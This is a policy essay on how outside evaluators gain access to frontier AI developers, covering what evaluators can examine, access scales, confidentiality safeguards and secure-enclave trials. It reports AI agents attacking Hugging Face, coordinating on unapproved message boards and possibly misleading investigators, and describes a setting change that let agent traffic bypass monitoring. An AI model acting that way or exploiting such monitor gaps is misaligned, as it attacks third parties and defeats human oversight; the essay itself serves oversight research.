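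The Cato Institute, by contrast, argues for voluntary commitments because they can change as quickly as the technology does and avoid fixing today's rough methods in law. Public promises also have some legal force, since the FTC can take action against a company that breaks them. But that enforcement doesn't cover companies that make no promises, and it may discourage them from making any.

The worry about rough methods is a good argument against making developers pass a test, because a bad test could block safe models and approve dangerous ones. Hassabis had this in mind when he put the voluntary phase first. The same worry is a much weaker argument against making developers admit evaluators. Evaluators with good access can find out that a company's monitoring does not work even without an agreed pass mark, and they will learn what a sensible pass mark would be partly by looking. Legislators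 could require access now and leave the power to block releases for later.

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills in Congress that would go further than that. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations for the evaluations, and MONITOR would require approval before every release. OpenAI endorsed FRONTIER in September, before the revision. The bipartisan SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It is the only one of the three that would have led to tests of the models in the summer's incidents before they got out, assuming the evaluators did their job.

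Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. The Illinois audits begin in January 2028. Unless Congress moves faster, no American law will require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators before then.

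## Settling what observers may examine, and for how long

Until a law sets the terms, an evaluator can examine only what the developer agrees to show. The usual test before a release shows very little of the company. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, with access to the finished model, a version without its safety restrictions and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. Other evaluators have had less access, but METR still could not learn from any of this whether OpenAI had its own agents under control. Two weeks later, agents running the same model were among those that attacked Hugging Face.

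Evaluators who want to examine the company as well have more to negotiate, starting with the question they are there to answer.

### Agreeing on the question

Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators begin with three areas of a developer's internal use of AI. One is agent monitoring, including whether anyone reviews the alerts. Another is the restrictions on what agents can do, and whether agents can get around them. The last is alignment, where evaluators look for deception and for models that game their tests.

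Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. In its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator takes the developer's specific safety claims and tries to verify or falsify each one. A claim such as "we monitor every internal agent" is false if a single agent runs unmonitored, whereas an evaluator can look into "alignment" for months without anyone having to give a definite answer.

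Apollo will try this method at OpenAI, under one of four agreements with evaluators that OpenAI announced on 16 November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside the company for four months. It will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert the controls on them.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
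3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Apollo could disprove any of the first three claims with one clear counterexample, but it can support them only by searching hard and finding nothing. The third claim also depends on the fourth, because if a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace in its reasoning, clean records would be weak evidence that it had never tried.

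Evaluators doing claim-based work may also miss problems the developer never thought to make a claim about. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessments to broaden over time, to uncover what they call "unknown unknowns".

The questions agreed for an investigation also determine what readers can conclude from its report, as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows. Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) agreed seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July and answered them in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question.

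The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI also set the period to be examined, from 26 June to 13 July. At the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI said that agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems had continued after 13 July. The investigation produced a detailed account of the agents' behaviour but no verdict on OpenAI's safety practices. Someone who heard only that outsiders had investigated the incident would probably assume that they had also assessed those practices.

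### Systems, staff and documents

Once the parties have a question, they have to decide what evidence the evaluators can use to answer it. Documents are the easiest kind to share. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR reviews parts of them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report's section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of answering such surveys accurately. A document review like this can expose a weak argument, but it cannot supply the missing evidence, and it depends on the documents being accurate.

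Access to systems lets evaluators find things the developer does not know about and so could not have written down. METR reports that in March one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research did similar work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, separately from the Hugging Face investigation. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. The researchers also found new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the fixes.

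Staff can tell evaluators where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face breach. If that is right, an evaluator could have learned of those concerns in an afternoon of interviews but might never have found them in a log. People misremember, defend their own work and worry about their jobs, but an evaluator who also has access to systems can check what they say.

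Even with all three kinds of evidence, it matters who picks the data. For the first two visits of the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI provided about 285 agent transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. An evaluator working from such a set mostly sees agents that the company already suspects. For the third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, for a total of about 1,300. It chose the added set by a simple search for agents that had used the message board where the attack was organised. Wijk and colleagues then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any evaluator who must rely on a developer's data could run a similar check.

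The investigators also had about 1.2 million entries from the board, far more than three people could read. They used AI agents to analyse the material, spending roughly $400,000 in credits, or about $67,000 a day, which OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They also say the work would have been infeasible in the time without it. Access therefore includes computing power, and an agreement that provides data without the means to analyse it gives observers much less than it seems to.

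### Access parity and refused requests

Under access parity, evaluators may see whatever the developer's own risk staff may see. A list of permitted materials would cover only what the parties had thought of beforehand. Parity also makes violations fairly easy to detect, because evaluators can compare their access with that of the risk staff working alongside them.

Under parity, outsiders get only the access that staff have. If a company keeps its own risk team away from the training systems, outsiders will not see them either. Wijk and colleagues faced a similar limit. They could not query the main model involved in the attack, an internal research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Parity gave them no grounds for complaint, but they could not run experiments on the model they were investigating.

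Evaluators therefore need a way to ask for more. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluators the reason. Evaluators would then not have to prove in advance that a file will be useful.

Apollo's agreement, by contrast, limits access to agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable but hard to enforce when the permitted grounds are so wide. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant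 to a model's risks. This overlap is likely to be greatest in training, the subject of Apollo's first claim.

Delay can do as much damage as an outright refusal, and it is harder to object to because a refusal at least leaves a record. If a dataset takes three weeks to arrive, an evaluator with a four-month engagement loses about a sixth of their time, and one with six weeks loses half. An agreement could set a deadline for answering requests and let the evaluators publish how often the developer missed it.

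Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. The lowest tier carries out narrow investigations, the middle tier receives more information, and the highest tier has employee-like access. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reports that SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The tiers let Anthropic try out an evaluator on a small task before giving it broader access. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator that wants more access has a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

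Developers can apparently announce employee-like access well before they grant it. In September, Accenture's Faculty became the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Its tasks include adversarial testing, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, and Anthropic promised it access "comparable to an employee's". ITPro reported that the details were "still being worked out", although the two companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in the area over five years. A month later METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as early and more limited.

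### How long to stay and when to come

An engagement can have a fixed end date, run until the evaluators have finished, or continue indefinitely. A fixed term is easiest to plan and staff, but nobody knows at the start how long the work will take. The Hugging Face investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but used six, because they found gaps in their data and OpenAI invited them back twice. Each return visit led them to expand and revise their report significantly. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to publish an account based on a small set of transcripts that the company had picked. The extra days depended on OpenAI's goodwill, so a better agreement would give evaluators a right to extend, perhaps up to a set limit.

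Findings from a fixed visit also go out of date quickly. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. By the time they published their summary on 22 October, its description of the system was three months old. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, which lets evaluators see changes and test whether fixes work. Until that is possible, they suggest regular visits of flexible length, with extra ones after serious incidents.

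Continuous assessment is expensive, and a few dozen organisations cannot supply permanent teams to every developer. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. AI analysis at the rate of the Hugging Face investigation would cost nearly $17 million over 250 working days, excluding salaries, which is almost a quarter of that sum. Routine work should use far less computing, but it would still need funding. Evaluators who work in a company's offices for years may also start to adopt its views, so the agreement should require them to rotate.

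Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors base how often they examine something on how fast it changes. They would periodically examine governance and safety culture in depth, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for settings that can change from one day to the next. This seems a sensible use of scarce staff, and it would work alongside a small permanent team.

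Visits also need a trigger. In most early engagements, the developer invited evaluators when it suited the company. That is reasonable for a pilot, but a permanent arrangement of this kind would let a developer schedule visits for months when there is little to observe.

Periodic assessment removes that choice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers whole companies, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals whether or not anyone is releasing a model. It assesses whether a company's internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start operating without human knowledge or permission. Regular visits can still miss a great deal. If evaluators come for three weeks in every thirteen, a seven-day problem that starts at a random time would overlap with their visit only about 31% of the time, since (21 + 7) ÷ 91 ≈ 0.31. The main part of the Hugging Face incident,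 as the investigators defined it, lasted seven days, from 7 to 13 July.

Event-based visits begin after something has gone wrong, so they are useful mainly for working out why. They need to start quickly, because records disappear and staff move on. METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, covering the questions to ask and the access investigators might need. METR and OpenAI reached their agreement the next day, 16 days after the end of the period under investigation. If they had already settled the terms, the investigators could have started while the agents were still running.

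Unannounced visits stop a developer from tidying up beforehand, but they are awkward to combine with security checks and with having the right staff available. Permanent evaluators provide most of the same benefit if they can open the monitoring logs on any day, because the developer doesn't know which day they will choose.

### Two scales for describing access

"Deep access" can mean very different things, which makes engagements hard to compare. Two scales published in January 2026 are meant to make such descriptions more precise. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how much an evaluator can do with a model and how much the developer reveals about it.

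| Level | What the evaluator has | What the evaluator can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning, and minimal information | That the model has certain weaknesses or dangerous abilities, if they turn up | Whether other dangerous abilities exist |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Some view of the model's internals and substantial information | Much more about how likely particular behaviour is and where to look for it | What the model could do after further training |
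| AL3, "white-box" | Full view of the internals, the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information | The most accurate assessment of the model's abilities | How the company uses and supervises the model |

Moving from AL1 to AL2 can make it easier for an evaluator to detect rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only ask questions, and who asks 1,000 times, has about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), and would need to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance. If the developer shares log-probabilities, the logarithms of the chances the model gives to each possible next word, the evaluator can add them up for the whole answer to get its probability without waiting for the model to produce it. This works only for wordings that the evaluator thinks of checking.

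At AL3 the evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. This can reveal abilities that the model normally conceals or refuses to use.

Time matters at every access level, and evaluators' time with a model before release has ranged from less than a week to more than 20 business days. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 for a release with significantly greater capabilities. They would use AL3 for a sudden leap in capabilities, or when the decision to release depends on the results. They also match the three levels to the EU code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not define the term.

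By this measure, METR had black-box access in its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the model's reasoning and a version without restrictions, but METR did not list access to the model's internals among the things OpenAI provided.

Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels grade the audit as a whole.

| Level | What an auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | That a particular system has certain properties, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice in January 2026; proposed as a baseline for every frontier developer |
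| AAL-2 | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The same across the full range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

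An evaluator could have AL3 access to a model and still reach only AAL-1, because examining the model's internals does not show whether anyone at the company reads the alerts. METR's October arrangement at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. It covers the company's practices as well as its models, and METR's staff can check much of what people tell them. But no engagement so far could catch a company determined to lie. Wijk and colleagues noticed no evidence of redaction in their transcripts but had to rely on OpenAI's word that nothing had been redacted.

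Neither scale takes account of how many people do the work or how long they stay, and those differ widely.

| Engagement | Size and length | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Two people, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Three people, six days | Seven questions on the Hugging Face attack |
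| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people, as part of a promised ongoing arrangement | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people, four months | Four claims about subversion |
| METR at OpenAI, announced in November | First of two intended assessments | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
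| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced in November | A team of embedded researchers | The inner workings of models during training |

### The November agreements and Altman's pledge

The agreements of 16 November were the first chance to see what Altman's promise of employee-like access meant. OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on what each evaluation needs, these include intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff.

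This is a real advance on testing through an API. Apollo can examine training records, including the reasoning and rewards that OpenAI logged. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and can also teach it to cheat. The training records and this run are the places to look for the causes of the summer's incidents.

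Critics say this access still falls far short of what an employee can see. Von Arx points out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious safety concern is unlikely to raise it on those terms. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

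The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners, but adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Amodei had named such checks as a main purpose of embedded evaluators. OpenAI's announcement acknowledges in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz quotes Mikita Balesni, who had recently left OpenAI and wrote that auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access that week, and that colleagues could not explain why this was happening after Altman's promise. Balesni was one of three safety researchers whom, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had dismissed. All three criticised the agreements. They may have a grievance, but they also saw the negotiations from the inside, and the published terms support their main point.

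Goodfire's assignment is the hardest to call outside observation. Its specialists in the inner workings of models will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. The work could make the models safer, but it resembles consultancy. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

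OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list and seek official statements about things they learned informally. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but it doesn't explain why the approved list is necessary, since Anthropic had by then encouraged its employees to treat METR's team much like colleagues.

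The Slack complaint is a little less clear-cut. Much of company-wide chat has nothing to do with safety, and opening all of it would expose more secrets than most assessments require. Evaluators could instead join the channels of the teams that run monitoring and respond to incidents, where they could see whether staff took an alert seriously before knowing anyone was checking. Charnock and colleagues include messaging channels among the ways to learn from staff.

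The November agreements fall short of Altman's pledge by the standard of access parity, most clearly on contact with staff. They probably satisfy the White House accord, which OpenAI cited in the announcement. The accord requires only that OpenAI engage an outside auditor by the end of December. OpenAI has outlined two further assessments that would go deeper. A second METR project would examine monitoring more broadly, but OpenAI and METR have yet to agree on its scope. Transluce's second phase, planned for early 2027, would include information on how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release a model.

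## Protecting trade secrets, model weights and test questions during the work

An evaluator with wider access can find more but can also leak more. Developers cite this risk when refusing requests for access, and sometimes it is a good reason. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a test loses most of its value once the developer has seen the questions. Safeguards therefore need to protect each side's secrets from the other side as well as from thieves.

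### What each side has to lose

| Secret | Who could misuse a leak | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Foreign states, competitors | Run a copy of the model with its safeguards removed |
| Training methods | Foreign states, competitors, criminals, insiders | Build a similar model without paying for the research |
| Staff know-how | Competitors | Hire or question someone who has picked it up |
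| Weaknesses in security and monitoring | Hackers, and perhaps the company's own AI agents | Break in, or act without anyone noticing |
| Third parties' data, such as customers' conversations | Criminals, and rivals of the customers | Commit fraud or blackmail, or spy on a business |
| The evaluator's unpublished questions and grading methods | The developer, and people looking for dangerous knowledge | Train the model to pass the test, or learn what the questions give away about weapons or hacking |

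Weights are the most serious loss because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A 2026 paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, uses the case as an example of accidental exposure (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). The paper also cites a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing information about the company's AI training centres, so insiders pose a risk of theft whether or not a company lets evaluators in.

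Know-how is harder to guard. It includes, according to Charnock and colleagues, how engineers approach security problems and get agents to perform better. An evaluator can learn this in casual conversation without taking any documents, and nobody can delete it afterwards.

Security weaknesses are hard to keep confidential because finding them is often the evaluator's job. During its March visit to Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting made the company's software mislabel an agent's traffic, which then bypassed the monitoring. Until a company fixes a flaw like that, attackers could use a description of it to exploit it. An agent trying to avoid oversight could do the same if it could read the evaluator's report, so evaluators should keep such findings out of any system that the company's agents can search.

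Leaked test questions can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 10% of an evaluator's 1,000 prompts, and the developer sees 800 of the prompts and trains the model to refuse those. If the training does not carry over to other prompts, the model will still fail on about 20 of the 200 prompts the developer did not see. Its measured failure rate across all 1,000 falls to 2%, while its failure rate on new prompts is still 10%.

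A developer can train on an evaluator's test questions without meaning to cheat. Prompts sent through an API arrive on the developer's servers, and from there they could end up in training data. Developers usually promise not to keep the prompts, but evaluators have had no way to check. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

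### Safeguards from the first day to the last

Other industries have shown valuable secrets to outsiders for decades, and Charnock and colleagues have collected many of their methods.

Protecting secrets starts with vetting the observers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, needs a state's consent to each inspector it sends, partly so that the state can protect its industrial secrets. A developer could ask for a similar right to refuse observers. But it could use that right to keep out an evaluator known for harsh reports, so the agreement should allow refusals only for a stated security reason.

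Evaluators' organisations need vetting too. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors must show they can handle privileged access before they receive it. That is fair, though it will cost a small non-profit more than a large consultancy. The Forum also wants assessors to get only the minimum information necessary. This is harder to defend, because nobody knows at the start which file will matter and because it is close to the opposite of access parity.

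Evaluators then sign confidentiality agreements. When the European Central Bank (ECB) inspects a bank on site, outside members of the inspection team sign individually, and a developer's agreement could likewise bind each evaluator personally as well as their employer. This deters leaks and lets the developer sue an evaluator who breaks the agreement, but it can't undo the harm once a competitor has learned a training method.

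On arrival, evaluators leave their own devices outside, as visitors do at the secure facilities where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. They use devices that the developer manages instead. On a laptop it manages, the developer can block copying and cut off access within minutes.

Charnock and colleagues argue that onsite work can be safer than testing over the internet, because remote evaluators need credentials that a thief could steal, and leaked keys can stay valid for months. This is convincing for weights and internal systems, but onsite work puts know-how at greater risk, since someone in the office overhears conversations that a remote tester would not.

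A stolen login is dangerous even if its owner is honest. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorised people used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The contractor was not an evaluator, but an evaluator's login could have been used in the same way. A month earlier, Anthropic itself had revealed information about the model by misconfiguring its web publishing software.

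Logins usually follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each person access only to what their task requires. ECB inspectors, for example, get read-only access to the relevant systems. Read-only access is enough for reading logs, but an evaluator testing whether the monitoring catches a misbehaving agent has to run such an agent. Access parity, which gives evaluators the same access as the company's own staff, would solve this wherever staff run such tests.

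Escorts and separate rooms reduce what evaluators see by accident. A bank under ECB inspection must provide secured offices with workstations in a lockable room. In American secure facilities, visitors without clearance have an escort at all times. IAEA inspectors keep to agreed "strategic points" in a nuclear facility, and the state may send its own people with them. An AI developer could give evaluators a room away from its product teams.

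Activity logs and limits on copying control what information leaves the building, as they do in American patent lawsuits. When one software company sues another, its experts may need to read the other's source code. They read it on the owner's secured computer, at the offices of the owner's lawyers, and may not take copies away. The owner logs every inspection. These lawsuits are probably the closest parallel to observing frontier AI developers, because the experts work for the owner's opponent and the code may be the owner's most valuable asset.

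Researchers who use sensitive health records must analyse them inside a controlled computer system, and staff check the results before release. An evaluator could similarly draft a whole report on the developer's machines, with a check for secrets at the end.

When the work ends, evaluators return their devices and delete whatever they hold, and the developer closes the evaluators' accounts. Charnock and colleagues draw on US federal guidance for security testing, which covers how testers should store and dispose of what they collect. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, because an account left open may go unnoticed for months.

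The last safeguard is a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join one of the developer's rivals. Senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from institutions they have supervised, and senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a top financial post at a client. These rules are weaker precedents than they look, because they stop inspectors from going easy on a future employer but don't stop them from taking a bank's secrets to its competitor.

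A cooling-off clause might also fail in court. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR are all in California, where courts refuse to enforce most agreements that stop people from changing jobs. Developers there already face this risk from their own staff, who can move straight to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator under strong restrictions could be less of a threat than an employee, but that depends on whether the restrictions can be enforced.

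### RUSI's framework for matching safeguards to access

Applying every safeguard to every visitor would be expensive, so RUSI's framework is meant to help the two sides choose among them. It came out of three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with 39 experts in all, including staff of frontier developers. Google supported the project.

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories. An outsider might steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it or get past its safeguards. Someone might also expose information by accident, steal an evaluator's credentials or keep using access after it should have ended. The matrix in their paper rates how much each kind of access contributes to each danger. "High" means that the attack would be much harder without that access. These are some of the ratings:

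| What the evaluator can reach | Stealing the model | Rebuilding it | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Model internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium |
| Model internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
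| The developer's test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Even letting an evaluator ask a model questions carries a risk, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with answers from OpenAI's models. But paying customers can ask questions too, so an evaluator's access adds little to this risk unless the model is unreleased or lacks its usual restrictions.

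Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access overall. Evaluators want this access so they can fine-tune the model. Under the framework, they would do so in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the environment. They would alter a copy of the model that no customer will use, and the developer could destroy that copy afterwards.

The framework lists technical, procedural and contractual controls for each danger. Developers are responsible for the technical controls, such as hardware security keys, and share nearly all the others with evaluators. This division makes sense because only the developer can configure its own systems. It also makes it harder to blame an evaluator for a breach that better configuration would have prevented.

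The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Most of the incidents they draw on did not involve evaluators. The matrix also has no row for conversations with staff, through which an embedded team would learn most of a company's know-how. It covers only what the developer hands over, so it offers little help to an evaluator who wants to keep test questions secret from the developer.

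Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to develop the framework by agreeing on common terms for access levels and shared standards for granting and revoking access, and by collecting data on what goes wrong. The data would be the most useful, because developers would find it much harder to cite security as a reason for refusing a request if several years of observation produced no leaks from evaluators.

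### How a secure enclave keeps both sides' secrets

Nearly all of these safeguards depend on people keeping promises or on other people watching them. A secure enclave replaces some of that trust with hardware. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip also produces an "attestation", a signed record of the software it is running, which outsiders can check.

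An enclave normally protects one customer from the cloud company that owns the machine. A private test of a private model has two customers who don't fully trust each other, so they must also agree on what the software will do. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a procedure for this:

1. Each side puts its secret material on its own server, along with a mock version that has the same format but invented contents.
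2. A researcher writes the test using the mock versions and sets rules for what may go in, what may come out and who gets the results.
3. Both sides read the code and approve it. They can also check the attestation, which shows whether the enclave is running the software they expect.
4. Each side sends its real material to the enclave through an encrypted channel, and the test runs there.
5. The agreed recipients get the results. The enclave then shuts down and deletes everything else.

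The rules on output matter as much as the encryption, because without them a researcher could submit a test that printed the model's weights, and the enclave would run it.

### The trials of 2024 and 2026

Trask and colleagues tried this in 2024 with Anthropic, what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. None of the material was secret. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old and tiny model that anyone can download, instead of a Claude model, and the institute supplied five rows from a public biology dataset.

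With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that, about 4%. Reaching agreement took almost all the rest, even though nothing was at stake.

The trial showed that two organisations could go through the procedure together, but not that an enclave could protect a real frontier model. The researcher could see the model's design, which a developer would want to hide. Trask and colleagues also warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster might reveal information about the model.

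Two years later, Google DeepMind allowed a test of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest of its generation. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot on 27 August. The enclave ran on Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of AI companies, tested the model with unreleased safety prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

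The hardest part was that each side had to approve the other's software, but Google did not want to show how it runs its models, and evaluators may not want to show how they grade them. According to MINT Research's summary of the pilot's technical report, the developer breaks its code into small pieces and hides the sensitive ones. The hidden pieces may use only operations on an approved list, none of which can reach the network, and a program checks this automatically. An evaluator can then approve the hidden code without reading it, because that code cannot send the test questions out.

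This worked only partly. Rebuilding the model's software entirely from open-source parts was too big a job, so some of Google's code stayed outside the check, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published description, because each build requires private signing keys.

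Given these gaps, Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" holds only if Google's software did what Google said it did. AVERI had much better protection than an ordinary API would have given it, but it still had to trust the company it was testing. An attestation service run by someone other than Google would remove much of the need for that trust.

The pilot also ran on a single chip, whereas the strongest models need many working together. The technical report puts the extra computing an enclave requires below 5%, citing measurements by Nvidia, which makes the chips. As in 2024, the main demand was on people's time, which in this pilot went to legal agreements and reviewing code. The public learned nothing about Gemini's safety from the pilot, because AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and nobody published a score.

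*Attestable Audits* (2025) lists attacks that researchers have demonstrated on enclaves, including side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing. The system it proposes lets the parties withdraw approval from a version of the enclave software once someone finds a flaw, which helps protect future tests but not secrets that have already leaked.

An enclave can also prove which software ran without proving that the model inside is the one customers use, so a developer could load a better-behaved version. To guard against this, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights it deploys, which the evaluator would compare with a fingerprint of the weights in the enclave.

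So far, enclaves suit fixed sets of test questions. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed a system for partly examining a model's internals inside an enclave. Tinfoil (2026), which supplies the platform, says the auditor would receive only the results of a computation that both sides had agreed on. That would allow deeper tests, but still only of the model. Embedded evaluators could leave the private question sets to an enclave and spend their time examining the company.

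### When a court asks for the files

Even a developer that takes every precaution can lose control of a secret, because a court can order whoever holds a document to produce it, which is known as compelled disclosure. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, an American bank.

In 2019 a hacker obtained data on about 100 million people from Capital One. The bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate, and customers who were suing the bank asked for Mandiant's report. American courts usually let a party withhold documents prepared for a lawsuit, and Capital One argued that the report was one of these. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over, because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons even if nobody had sued.

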